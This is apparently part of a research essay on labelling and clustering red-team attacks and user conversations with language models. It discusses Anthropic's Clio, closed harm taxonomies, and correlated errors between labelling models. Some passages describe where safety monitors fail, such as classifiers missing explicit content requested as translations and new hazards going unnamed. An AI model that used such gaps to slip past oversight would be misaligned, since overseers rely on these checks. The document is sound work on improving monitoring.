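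Changing a list also disrupts whatever people were using it for. Bowker and Star describe how the US government decided in 1997 to let people choose more than one race on its forms. They expected the change to cost at least several million dollars. Many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it because they feared losing distinctions that mattered for policy. A team with a labelling model can relabel its old attacks far more cheaply than a government can repeat a census. But its earlier figures for misinformation and self-harm would still change, and anyone who had relied on them would need to know why.

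### What closed lists do well

Teams still have good reasons to keep a closed list. To find out whether its new model gives out more self-harm advice than the old one, a developer has to count the same category for both. Open-ended names make this harder, since one run might produce "suicide encouragement" and the next "dangerous advice to people in distress". European regulators would have a similar problem if every platform described its moderation decisions in its own words.

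A fixed list also lets a team track a hazard over several years, as long as the definitions and the labelling model stay the same. A team that switched from GPT-5.6 Terra to Astra might see the "other" category grow enormously without any change in the attacks, if the differences between the two models in the Arctic experiment carry over to labelling.

Finally, a list makes it clear who should act. A company can send everything labelled "child sexual exploitation" to the people who handle its legal duties and "malware" to its security engineers. A cluster with a new name may go unread for a long time because nobody is responsible for it. The same can happen to "other", so a team that uses a residual category should assign a particular person to read what the model puts there.

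## Naming clusters without a list

An analyst can also give the labelling model no categories and ask it to describe what it finds. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic to sort Claude.ai conversations. They wanted it to reveal "unknown unknowns", meaning risks and uses that nobody at the company had anticipated. Clio mostly handles ordinary conversations rather than red-team attacks, so its results apply only loosely to attacks. But the team published its prompts in full, and others could use them almost unchanged on a set of attacks.

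Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August and let three outside research groups run studies with it (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the prompts as substantially the same as in 2024.

### What the naming model sees

In the 2024 version, Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, wrote the summaries, k-means grouped them into clusters, and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the clusters. For each cluster, Sonnet received 50 random summaries from inside it and the 50 summaries from other clusters that were closest to its centre. Sonnet had to write a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The name had to suit most of the summaries inside the cluster and distinguish them from those outside. The prompt contained no list of harms and no text from Anthropic's usage policy.

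The outside summaries discourage stock categories. In a red-team dataset, the forty attacks about dead mothers might have neighbours in which a chatbot poses as a bank, a celebrity or a police officer. "Impersonation" fits those too, so it does a poor job of setting the forty apart. One way to express this is

contrast = (share of inside summaries the name fits) − (share of outside summaries the name fits).

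If "impersonation" fits all forty attacks and 35 of the 50 outside summaries, its contrast is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. "Role-play as a user's dead parent" might fit all forty attacks and only one outside summary, for a contrast of 0.98. Sonnet doesn't calculate anything like this, but it is instructed to give the kind of name that would have a high contrast.

Contrasting a cluster with its neighbours only rules out names that also fit the neighbours. If the nearest summaries were about coping with grief, "impersonation" would still set the cluster apart. This is more likely among ordinary conversations, where a harmful cluster often has harmless neighbours, than among attacks. Contrast can also hide a hazard when k-means splits it into two clusters. If a neighbouring cluster held forty attacks about dead husbands, "role-play as a dead relative" would fit both clusters, and the names that best distinguish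 them would be about mothers and husbands. The shared hazard might not appear in any name until the model wrote a heading for both clusters.

Tamkin and colleagues also asked for specific names, giving "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as a good example and "Write erotic content" as a bad one. Most headings in a usage policy are about as general as the bad example. When the clusters concern users' requests, the name must also be an instruction, such as "Brainstorm ideas for a birthday party". A policy noun like "misinformation" doesn't fit that form, so the model has to describe what the user wanted written or done.

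The prompt also tells the model to assume neither good nor bad faith. Words such as "fraud" and "harassment" include a judgement about intent, so a model following this instruction should describe the act instead. But the same prompt says not to hesitate to identify harmful topics, because monitoring requires specificity. That could reasonably lead a model to write "fraud" after all.

In an early experiment without such instructions, Mu, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for the topics of tweets that gave reasons for avoiding COVID vaccines (*Large Language Models Offer an Alternative to the Traditional Approach*). It produced "Vaccine", "COVID Vaccination" and "Vaccine Hesitancy", which describe the whole dataset and don't distinguish between the tweets in it. The equivalent for red-team attacks would be a cluster called "harmful request". Results improved when Mu and colleagues told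 the models to avoid broad topics and explained what the tweets were about. LLaMA-2-7B had not given such general names even before this change, so the problem was partly specific to GPT-3.5. The prompt also limited each topic to fewer than three words, which is enough for "impersonation" but leaves little space for details, such as that the person impersonated is a dead parent.

### Where familiar categories can return

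The naming model receives only Haiku's summaries of the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had people check 200 summaries, half of them from conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, and the checkers judged 96 per cent accurate. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests, typically keeping the more harmful ones. Which requests the summary includes therefore depends on what Claude already regards as harmful. For example, if a user asks where to buy a knife and then spends thirty turns persuading the chatbot that the neighbours are spying on him, the summary may include the question about the knife and leave out the neighbours.

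The summary also depends on the question Haiku is given. For requests, Clio starts Haiku's answer with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to" and Haiku finishes the sentence, which leaves little room for what the chatbot did. An analyst can write a different question, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user, which is one of Anthropic's examples. That question would probably group the delusion conversations together, but somebody has to suspect the problem before asking it.

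Sample answers in the prompts could also introduce the developer's harm categories. Haiku's prompt includes three sample summaries, one about a user who asked how to make anthrax. Sonnet's prompt gives three examples of good names, including one about sexual role-play and one about blog spam, both familiar concerns for a moderation team. The samples are meant to show how specific an answer should be, but the experiments on political texts found that labelled examples can outweigh definitions. A cluster of mass-produced product reviews might therefore be named "blog spam" because that phrase was in the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues do not report trying other sample names.

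Claude also writes the broader headings. It proposes them from groups of about 40 clusters at a time, removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to a heading, and then rewrites each heading to fit the clusters assigned to it. In the instructions for proposing headings and removing duplicates, "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". This probably favours known harms over new ones, because a new harm usually has no clear phrase like "spread conspiracy theories" and needs a clumsy description that may not sound harmful.

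When Claude assigns clusters to headings, it must choose one for each, and the prompt offers no residual category. This is a closed list again, although Claude wrote the list itself and a program shuffles it so that its order doesn't bias the choice. The number of headings at each level shrinks by a constant ratio,

n_(l) / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)),

where n_(l) is the number of clusters at level l and L is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, ten headings at the top and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, which gives 100 headings in the middle. A cluster about an unfamiliar hazard would then be one of about a hundred under its top heading. Rewriting the heading afterwards corrects a poor fit for the group as a whole, but one odd cluster in a hundred is unlikely to change it. The cluster's own name survives underneath, so the damage is limited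 to analysts who stop at the headings.

Finally, the developer's harm taxonomy can enter through the people who read the cluster names. Anthropic's trust and safety team looks through clusters for likely violations of the usage policy, and Tamkin and colleagues give "incite hateful behavior" as an example of a name that would attract attention. A reviewer who had only the policy in mind would skip "Role-play as a user's dead parent", because it describes nothing the policy forbids. In some runs the team has searched more broadly. Before the 2024 US elections, it read clusters of political conversations to look for emerging or unknown harms. Most of the election activity that Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning, which its policy already banned. But removals are a poor measure of what the team discovered, since a company can hardly ban users for something its rules allow.

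Outside researchers see somewhat less than the company's own staff. Before sharing results in 2026, Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the open-ended clusters in each study, and the redactions covered descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. It also plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially to protect privacy. That will remove more rare topics from the studies it shares. (In 2024, the company's own safety investigations did not apply the minimum.)

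### Anthropic's warning about its cluster names

In the August 2026 appendix, Anthropic warns researchers that cluster names and descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", and it gives two causes. One is the wording of the prompts, including the slight preference for headings that describe harm. The other is Claude's tendency to name a problem, even a minor one, when asked to characterise a conversation. Claude can label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", for example, and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy".

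This is a developer's own statement that its model's habits affect cluster names, so it deserves more weight than an outsider's suspicion, but it is about severity rather than categories. "Uncredentialed legal advice" resembles an entry in a harm taxonomy, such as the MLCommons category for specialised advice. "Sycophancy", however, is a word AI researchers use for a fault in models, and a usage policy for customers would have little reason to mention it. Anthropic reports no names from another company's model for the same clusters, so the examples cannot show whether Claude's training is responsible or any model would write this way under these prompts.

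The advice also covers questions that require an answer about every conversation. If researchers ask Claude for a criticism of each conversation, it will find one even where it behaved well. Anthropic withheld one set of clusters from the group at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions. To avoid this problem, Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option, or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering.

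Such mistakes are hard to catch when privacy protections prevent anyone from reading the conversations in a cluster. Teams that study red-team attacks can check a label by reading the texts. Exaggeration is also less of a risk for them because nearly all their texts are attempts to cause harm, but a model biased toward finding harm could still use a severe, familiar word instead of an accurate description.

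### What the evaluations tested

Tamkin and colleagues' most prominent result is that Clio reconstructed the topics of a test dataset with 94 per cent accuracy. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower ones and then 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the categories. The researchers then supplied the 20 broad categories as headings and had Claude assign each cluster to one. They counted a conversation as correct if its cluster was assigned to the dataset category from which Claude had generated it.

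This is a good test of whether summarising and clustering keep different categories of conversation separate. It doesn't test whether the system can reveal an unknown category, because every conversation belonged to a category on the list. A better test would remove one category from the list and ask people who didn't know which one was missing to identify it from the cluster names.

Accuracy dropped to 84 per cent on 19,488 conversations about 18 concerning subjects, such as making illegal drugs or performing dangerous medical procedures at home. This was partly because some of the categories overlapped. Tamkin and colleagues also attribute the drop to Claude's evasive handling of harmful material, when it sorted the conversations and when it wrote them. If they are right, safety training can worsen labels by making them vague, without adding any of the developer's categories.

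A manual check of cluster names supports the same conclusion. People judged 99 per cent of names accurate for clusters of ordinary conversations and 96 per cent for clusters of conversations flagged by Anthropic's safety tools. The most common fault in the second group was a name that was too general about the type of harm. That group had only 83 clusters, so the 4 per cent judged inaccurate amounts to about three names. Its clusters contained harms that Anthropic's tools already recognised, and names might be less accurate for harms the tools miss.

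The 2024 checks found cluster names that were too vague, while the 2026 advice is to watch for names that are too severe. Both may be true, because the checks covered clusters of topics, and Anthropic says it never validated clusters of judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings.

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on the same test conversations without supplying any categories. They compared its headings with the original categories by eye, without a score. Most of the headings were sensible. Clio put most conversations about cheating at school under "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection". However, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", a heading so broad that almost any topic could go unnoticed under it.

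The researchers wrote some of the test material with a "helpful-only" version of Claude, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic could also have had this model name the clusters, as a rough stand-in for Claude before safety training, and checked whether the ordinary Claude's names were closer to the usage policy. Tamkin and colleagues report no such comparison.

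### Agreement with Anthropic's safety classifiers

In another study, Claude rated each of 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Tamkin and colleagues compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50).

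The researchers treated Claude's ratings as the ground truth for judging the classifiers. They justified this by citing a rank correlation of 0.84 between Claude's ratings and human ratings of the same 200 conversations they had used to check the summaries. But Claude, the classifiers and the human raters all came from Anthropic or followed its methods, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right and no evidence that they would notice a harm the company had overlooked.

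The disagreements were more useful. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a sword does. They had often missed sexually explicit material when users asked to have it translated. Comparing two systems from one developer can therefore reveal errors in either one, at least when they work differently.

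These errors all involved familiar kinds of harm, such as violence, hacking and sexual content. A hazard that neither system recognised would score low on both measures and look like a harmless cluster. It would also be missing from the plot that Tamkin and colleagues published, which leaves out clusters with an average rating below 1.75. The rating prompt's examples for higher scores are self-harm, threats of violence and illegal activity, so a conversation with a simulated dead mother might well get a 1 or a 2.

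### The spam network

The best evidence for Clio comes from September 2024, when many accounts were asking Claude for keywords that would help web pages rank higher in search engines. No single conversation broke the usage policy, since anyone may ask for keywords for a blog. Clio grouped the requests into one large cluster. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, the cluster appeared apart from the more popular topics on the map that analysts use to explore conversations. The trust and safety team then investigated the accounts, concluded that they belonged to a coordinated network, and removed them.

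Neither a classifier that judges conversations one at a time nor a labelling model with a closed list of harms could have found this network. The grouping may have mattered more than the name, because the network's size and the number of accounts doing the same thing revealed it. However, Tamkin and colleagues mention "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search engine optimisation) as a name that might lead an analyst to look further. The name describes what the users wanted without calling it abuse, leaving people to make that judgement.

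But Anthropic already had keyword lists and classifiers for catching spam, according to Platformer. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio also found accounts that all used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and accounts that resold access to Claude. In each case the pattern was new, but Anthropic already prohibited the conduct. They published no example of a harm that Anthropic had no rule against, although the company may have found some and not disclosed them.

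### Seed categories

Several other systems name groups of texts without a fixed list, but many start with a few examples, called seeds. In *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023), the model begins with two topics written by hand, each with a one-sentence description. It reads one document at a time and either picks an existing topic or adds a new one. Its results matched human categories better than those of older statistical methods. On Wikipedia articles, it scored 0.74 on a measure of how closely two groupings match, against 0.64 for the best alternative.

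Pham and colleagues also varied the seeds. Adding three more example topics for summaries of US congressional bills gave the worst match with human labels of all the settings they tried, although the differences were modest. Seeds intended for Wikipedia articles worked about as well on the bills as seeds intended for bills. This suggests that a couple of seeds mostly show the model what a topic should look like and don't determine its content. The measure can't confirm this, because it compares groupings with human labels and doesn't test whether the new names resembled the seeds.

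Two later steps in *TopicGPT* would be risky in a search for new hazards. First, the system deletes rare topics, which for the bills meant any topic the model had used fewer than ten times in a sample of 1,000. If 1.5 per cent of attacks involved a delusion, such a sample would contain about 15 of them, and the system would keep the topic only if the model gave at least ten of them the same name. Second, when the model sorts the full collection and answers "None" for a document, the software treats this as an error and asks again for a valid topic. Both choices are understandable because Pham and colleagues designed the system to summarise a collection, and they advise users to try several thresholds so as not to lose important topics.

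*Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) applies a similar procedure to clusters of election advertisements, but without seeds. The model names the first cluster freely. For each later cluster, it is given the existing names and answers yes or no to whether one of them adequately describes the cluster. It writes a new name only if the answer is no. The early names therefore act as seeds for the later ones, and the order of the clusters is arbitrary, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. If a cluster of bank scams came first and was named "impersonation", the model might answer that this name also describes the dead-mother attacks. If the dead-mother attacks came first and were named "role-play as a dead parent", that name would plainly not describe the scams, and both clusters would get accurate names.

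LLooM condenses texts, clusters them and has a model write a concept for each cluster. Users can also guide it with seeds. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) used it to sort system prompts, the standing instructions companies give their chatbots. The researchers had already sorted some by hand, and they seeded LLooM with three questions from that work: what the prompt is, what it does, and what frames it. These questions are broad enough to exclude very little, but the seeds also included themes and example codes from the manual analysis, so the final categories are not evidence of what LLooM would have found unaided.

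The material in the prompt affects names as well. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) found that key terms from a cluster's papers had the most influence on its label, followed by the titles of representative papers. Titles of highly cited papers were less reliable because those papers are often untypical of their cluster. A red team that shows the model only its most successful attacks could get unreliable labels for the same reason. Older and simpler models also wrote somewhat different labels from newer and larger ones, but this result doesn't show whether labels differ by developer.

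None of these studies has one model name the same clusters with and without a list of harms in the prompt, and then asks people which names describe the contents better. Pham and colleagues come closest, but their seeds were topics of legislation and general knowledge, on which a model has no policy.

### Combining free names with a list

A team that wants to find new hazards and also count old ones can let the model name the clusters freely, before the list can influence it, and then match the names to the usage policy. The matching step needs a "no match" option, and the team should keep the original name beside the category. Otherwise, matching would reduce "role-play as a dead parent" to "impersonation".

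This adds little to the computing cost. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that for 100,000 conversations, summarising costs $45.00, naming 1,000 clusters $3.75, and building the headings six cents. The larger burden is the time people spend reading clusters that match nothing. The counts are also unstable. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, so a rise in "fraud" between two months could come from the clustering alone.

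Another design is to supply the list and let the model propose new categories, as *TopicGPT* does with its growing list of topics. This produces fewer duplicate names and keeps the old categories stable. But the model must first reject every category on the list, and the experiments with "none of the above" suggest that models often accept a poor option instead. Broad categories make this worse, because a heading such as "deception" adequately describes many things. A team could reduce the problem by asking for a free description before showing the list, though that is close to the other design.

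Anthropic recommends a third arrangement to its research partners, in which classifiers with fixed categories measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters then show what each category contains. *HarmProfile* has a similar structure. It took its broad categories from safety standards, company policies and earlier benchmarks, keeping those that appeared repeatedly. GPT-5.5 then grouped finer topics into 131 named clusters, which show what the broad categories contain. This makes the counts steadier, but a harm that appears in only one source could be dropped at the start.

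This arrangement can also scatter a new hazard across categories before anyone clusters it. The delusion attacks in the earlier invented example ended up in three categories. Clustering within each category might still find three small groups with revealing names, which is much better than the category counts alone. But an analyst would have to notice that the three belong together, whereas clustering all the attacks at once might put the delusion attacks in a single group.

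Naming first and matching afterwards seems the best of the three for finding unlisted hazards, with a separate classifier for any figures that have to be comparable over time. A team unsure whether its list is distorting the names could have the same model name every cluster twice, with and without the list in the prompt, and read the clusters where the two names disagree. At 2024 prices, the second set of names would cost less than four dollars per thousand clusters.

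## Using labelling models from other sources

If one model names every cluster both with and without a list, any habit it learned in training will appear in both sets of names, so comparing them cannot reveal that habit. To detect it, the analyst needs names from a source with different training.

A second labelling model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. If both misname the dead-mother attacks "impersonation", the analyst learns nothing from the second name. Here, two models are independent if knowing that one has misnamed a cluster doesn't change the probability that the other has too. Models from different companies may not be independent, because they can still misname the same clusters.

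### Four candidates

Each possible source of second names removes a different influence on the first model's names.

| Source of the second names | What it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | One company's policy | Its own developer has a policy too |
| A model without safety training | Policy training as such | Outsiders can seldom get one |
| A base model, trained only to predict text | All instruction training | It follows a naming prompt unreliably |
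| People who have not seen the policy | The model's training altogether | They are slow and expensive |

Another developer's model is by far the easiest to try, but usage policies overlap so much that it may supply the same category.

A model without safety training, such as Anthropic's "helpful-only" Claude, would be a more direct test. Outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose parameters its developer has published) until it stops refusing requests, but this changes what the model agrees to do and may not change its categories. If a model without safety training produced better names, the reason could be that it is less evasive than the ordinary Claude in Clio's tests, rather than that it uses different categories.

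A base model only continues text. To get a cluster name from it, the analyst has to write text that a name would complete, such as a table of clusters with the last cell empty. The table would need some finished rows as examples, and the experiments on political texts suggest that these examples would affect the name it gives. A base model's training data may also include published usage policies.

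People bring categories from the law, the news and their own lives, and they may find the material upsetting. Their one large advantage is that they can read a cluster and report that it is strange without having a word for it. The experiments with "none of the above" suggest that models are worse at this.

### Two models and one new hazard

Suppose that each of two models misnames a cluster about a new hazard with probability p = 0.4. If their errors are independent, both misname it with probability p² = 0.16. If the errors have a correlation of r, the probability is

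P(both wrong) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

With r = 0.6 this is 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.304, nearly twice as high.

| Outcome for a cluster about a new hazard | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models name it well | 0.36 | 0.504 |
| One model misnames it | 0.48 | 0.192 |
| Both models misname it | 0.16 | 0.304 |

When the first model mislabels such a cluster, an independent second model would label it correctly 60 per cent of the time. If the two models' errors are correlated at r = 0.6, this falls to 24 per cent (0.096 / 0.4). The models then disagree on far fewer of the mislabelled clusters, so an analyst who reads only the disputed clusters will miss more of the errors.

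Two models can both mislabel a cluster but give it different names. If one writes "impersonation" and the other "grief counselling", the analyst has a reason to open the cluster. If the models choose the same wrong name in 60 per cent of the cases where both are wrong, the hazard stays hidden with probability 0.304 × 0.6 ≈ 0.18. We therefore need to measure both how often models are wrong about the same cases and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

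### Whether different developers' models agree when wrong

No published study appears to have measured either quantity for the names of red-team clusters. The closest evidence comes from tasks with an answer key.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average across all pairs was 60 per cent, against 33 per cent if models chose among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42 per cent against 12.7 per cent. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But a new hazard also has tempting wrong names, so models from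 different sources could still mislabel it in the same way.

Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer made little difference to how often two models agreed on wrong answers. It raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, after adjusting for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for other features such as architecture. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. An analyst who takes the best model from each of two developers may therefore be choosing two models with unusually similar errors.

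Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

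where the expected figure is for two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means no more agreement than that. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for how accurate those models were. If an analyst shows a second model the first model's label, such as "impersonation", and only asks it to approve or reject that label, a model with similar habits will probably approve, so the second model should write its own label first.

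Neither study reports the correlation r used in the calculation above, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) does. Nine models from seven developers classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The three highest correlations were all between models from different developers, and the highest was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46.

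Kohli converts the average correlation r̄ among n models into an effective number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r̄).

The nine models are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent models. Two labelling models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 1.25 independent models.

The best support for a figure as high as 0.6 comes from newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two replies was better. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.56 on RewardBench, a general benchmark, and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety benchmark. The safety figure may be somewhat too high, because a mistake in the answer key counts as an error by every model that answers correctly. The models disagreed with the key on 29 per cent of the safety pairs, and some of those pairs must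 be debatable.

Pairing one of the strong models with a small open-weight one gave a correlation of only 0.07 on RewardBench. Part of the drop is mechanical, since two models that err at very different rates cannot have highly correlated errors (here the ceiling would be roughly 0.5). Even so, the result suggests that a worse model can be a better second opinion. If the first model misnames a new hazard with probability 0.4 and a weaker one does so with probability 0.6, a correlation of 0.07 means that both fail with probability

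0.4 × 0.6 + 0.07 × √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.257,

which is still below the 0.304 for two equally good models that are highly correlated. The analyst would pay for this by reading many more clusters on which only the weaker model had gone wrong.

Political text annotation is closer to naming clusters than these tasks are, although it still uses a closed list and one text at a time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, measured how far two models' sets of errors overlap:

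overlap = (texts both models got wrong) / (texts at least one got wrong).

Among generative models, the kind an analyst would use to name clusters, the overlap averaged 0.52 on politicians' tweets labelled civil or uncivil, and 0.63 on a second dataset. Independent errors would have given about 0.13 and 0.12. If the models made errors about equally often, these overlaps imply error correlations of roughly 0.6 and 0.7. The overlap for the tweets is slightly inflated because two of the five entries were the same Mistral model with different prompts.

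Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also tested RoBERTa, an older kind of model that cannot chat, after training it on human labels for the task. Its errors overlapped with the generative models' errors by only 0.24 and 0.27, and it correctly labelled 182 of the 298 tweets that all five generative entries mislabelled. This is the closest thing to a test of a labelling model with no instruction or safety training, and the result is encouraging. But RoBERTa cannot name a new hazard, because it can only choose among categories for which people have already labelled examples. It also learned those categories from the researchers' labels, which may explain why its errors differ from the generative models' errors.

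### Agreement in open-ended writing

Studies of open-ended writing are closer in form to the task of a labelling model that names clusters freely instead of choosing from set options. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 prompts with many possible good answers, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. When they compared the answers as vectors, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may not provide real diversity if their training overlaps.

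Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same prompt will look alike because they share a subject. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8 for similarity, which the earlier study had treated as a sign of convergence. The earlier study's own pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so a shared subject doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study collected answers from people, so it remains unknown how much of the effect is specific to models.

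In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, fifteen models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, so this is close to an extreme case. But it shows that models from three companies can settle on the same image without a usage policy to guide them. They could settle on "impersonation" in the same way, and their agreement would then be weak evidence about the effects of safety training.

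Models do not always fail on the same items when the answers are open-ended. *From Outliers to Errors*, a 2026 audit of translations from Pali, found 150 passages that at least one of four models had seriously mistranslated, and in 132 of them only one model had done so. The count covers only translations already flagged as outliers, which may have favoured lone mistakes over shared ones.

### Where the shared mistakes come from

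The best choice among the four candidates depends on why models share mistakes. If the cause is that developers train them on similar policies, a model without safety training should not share those mistakes. If the cause is their common pretraining text, even a base model will repeat many of them.

The evidence is mixed. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that later training contributes. Hossain and colleagues tested one kind of later training directly by applying GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to three small models. The average correlation between errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This is evidence against preference training being a sufficient cause, but the three models had already had instruction training, so the experiment cannot show how the same training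 would affect a base model.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four developers about the features of 300 writing systems. The models differed in which scripts they knew well, but they overestimated and underestimated the same features. The paper attributes these shared errors to the web text that all four developers used, and safety training is unlikely to have caused mistakes about scripts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another type of automated judge, but its data could not separate shared training from other causes, such as unwritten marking conventions.

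Kohli estimates that panels of people contain about twice as many effective votes as the panel of models. To make the estimate, Kohli simulates ten annotators by drawing at random from the labels that 100 people gave each item. This ignores habits that particular people share across many items, so real annotators with similar backgrounds may be less independent than the estimate implies. A developer's own trust and safety staff would be a poor choice of annotators in any case, because they know the policy best.

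### Reading agreement and disagreement

Disagreement between two labelling models is a reason for a person to open the cluster, but it doesn't establish that either name is wrong. One model may write "romance scam" and the other "emotional manipulation for money", and both would be accurate. Somebody has to decide whether two names mean the same thing before counting them as a disagreement. Running one model twice on the same clusters also helps, because a model that often gives the same cluster names with different meanings will disagree with other models for reasons unrelated to their harm taxonomies.

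Agreement is harder to interpret, because the name may be right or the two models may share a category that doesn't fit. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera likewise point out that when every model mislabels a text, nobody can tell without human labels whether the codebook or the models are at fault. Even broad agreement can be wrong. Kohli's nine models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them, whereas models that erred independently would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. The same caution applies to the agreement between Google's and Alibaba's models on Bluesky posts.

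An analyst should therefore also read a random sample of the agreed clusters. If 5 per cent of them contain an unfamiliar hazard, a sample of 30 has nearly an 80 per cent chance of including at least one such cluster (1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79), though the analyst still has to recognise the hazard.

### Directing experts to the disputed cases

One 2026 study used disagreement between models to decide what experts should read. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked with two education researchers who were labelling what tutors do in online mathematics lessons. The codebook had 29 kinds of tutoring move, plus "none". Six models from six developers applied an early version of it to 6,595 remarks by tutors. For each remark the researchers calculated

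D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n,

where p_c is the share of the n models that chose label c. D is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if all six differ. A split of three against three gives 1 / log₂ 6 ≈ 0.39.

They then tried three ways of using the experts. In the first, the experts edited codebook revisions that GPT-5.6 Sol had proposed after seeing the disputed cases. In the second, they answered questions that the model had written about the disputes. In the third, each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks without seeing the models' answers, and explained every choice. In the second and third, GPT-5.6 Sol then used the experts' answers or explanations to rewrite the codebook. The researchers scored each version by having the six models apply it to 4,032 other remarks that the experts had already labelled.

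| Codebook | Accuracy of the models' labels |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Revised by the model alone | 53.1% |
| Model's revisions edited by experts (better version) | 53.7% |
| Revised from experts' answers to questions (best version) | 60.5% |
| Revised from experts' labels and explanations | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

The gains were largest where the models had disagreed most. For the ten most disputed labels, the third method raised weighted F1 from 0.295 to 0.568 and took each expert about three hours. The model's own revisions produced almost no gain, presumably because the model could detect that a boundary was unclear but had no information about where the experts wanted it.

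The comparison with six months of work is less impressive than it looks, because the experts did the three-hour task after those six months and could use what they had learned. The study also had no condition in which experts labelled randomly chosen remarks, so some of the gain may come from expert explanations in general rather than from choosing disputed cases. The researchers did confirm separately that the models' accuracy fell as their disagreement rose.

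The main limitation for red teams is that the list of labels barely changed during the project. The study shows that disputed cases can help experts sharpen existing categories, but it doesn't test whether those cases help anyone find a missing one. The method should be easy to adapt, since an analyst could write a short explanation for each disputed cluster and add a category when none fits. But any cluster that all six models put in the same wrong category would have a D of 0 and stay at the bottom of the ranking.

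### Exchanging one company's taxonomy for another's

Using another developer's model may only replace one company's taxonomy with another's. If Claude labels a cluster of fake reviews "inauthentic activity" and a GPT model labels it "fraud", the analyst has two policy headings but no plain description of the cluster.

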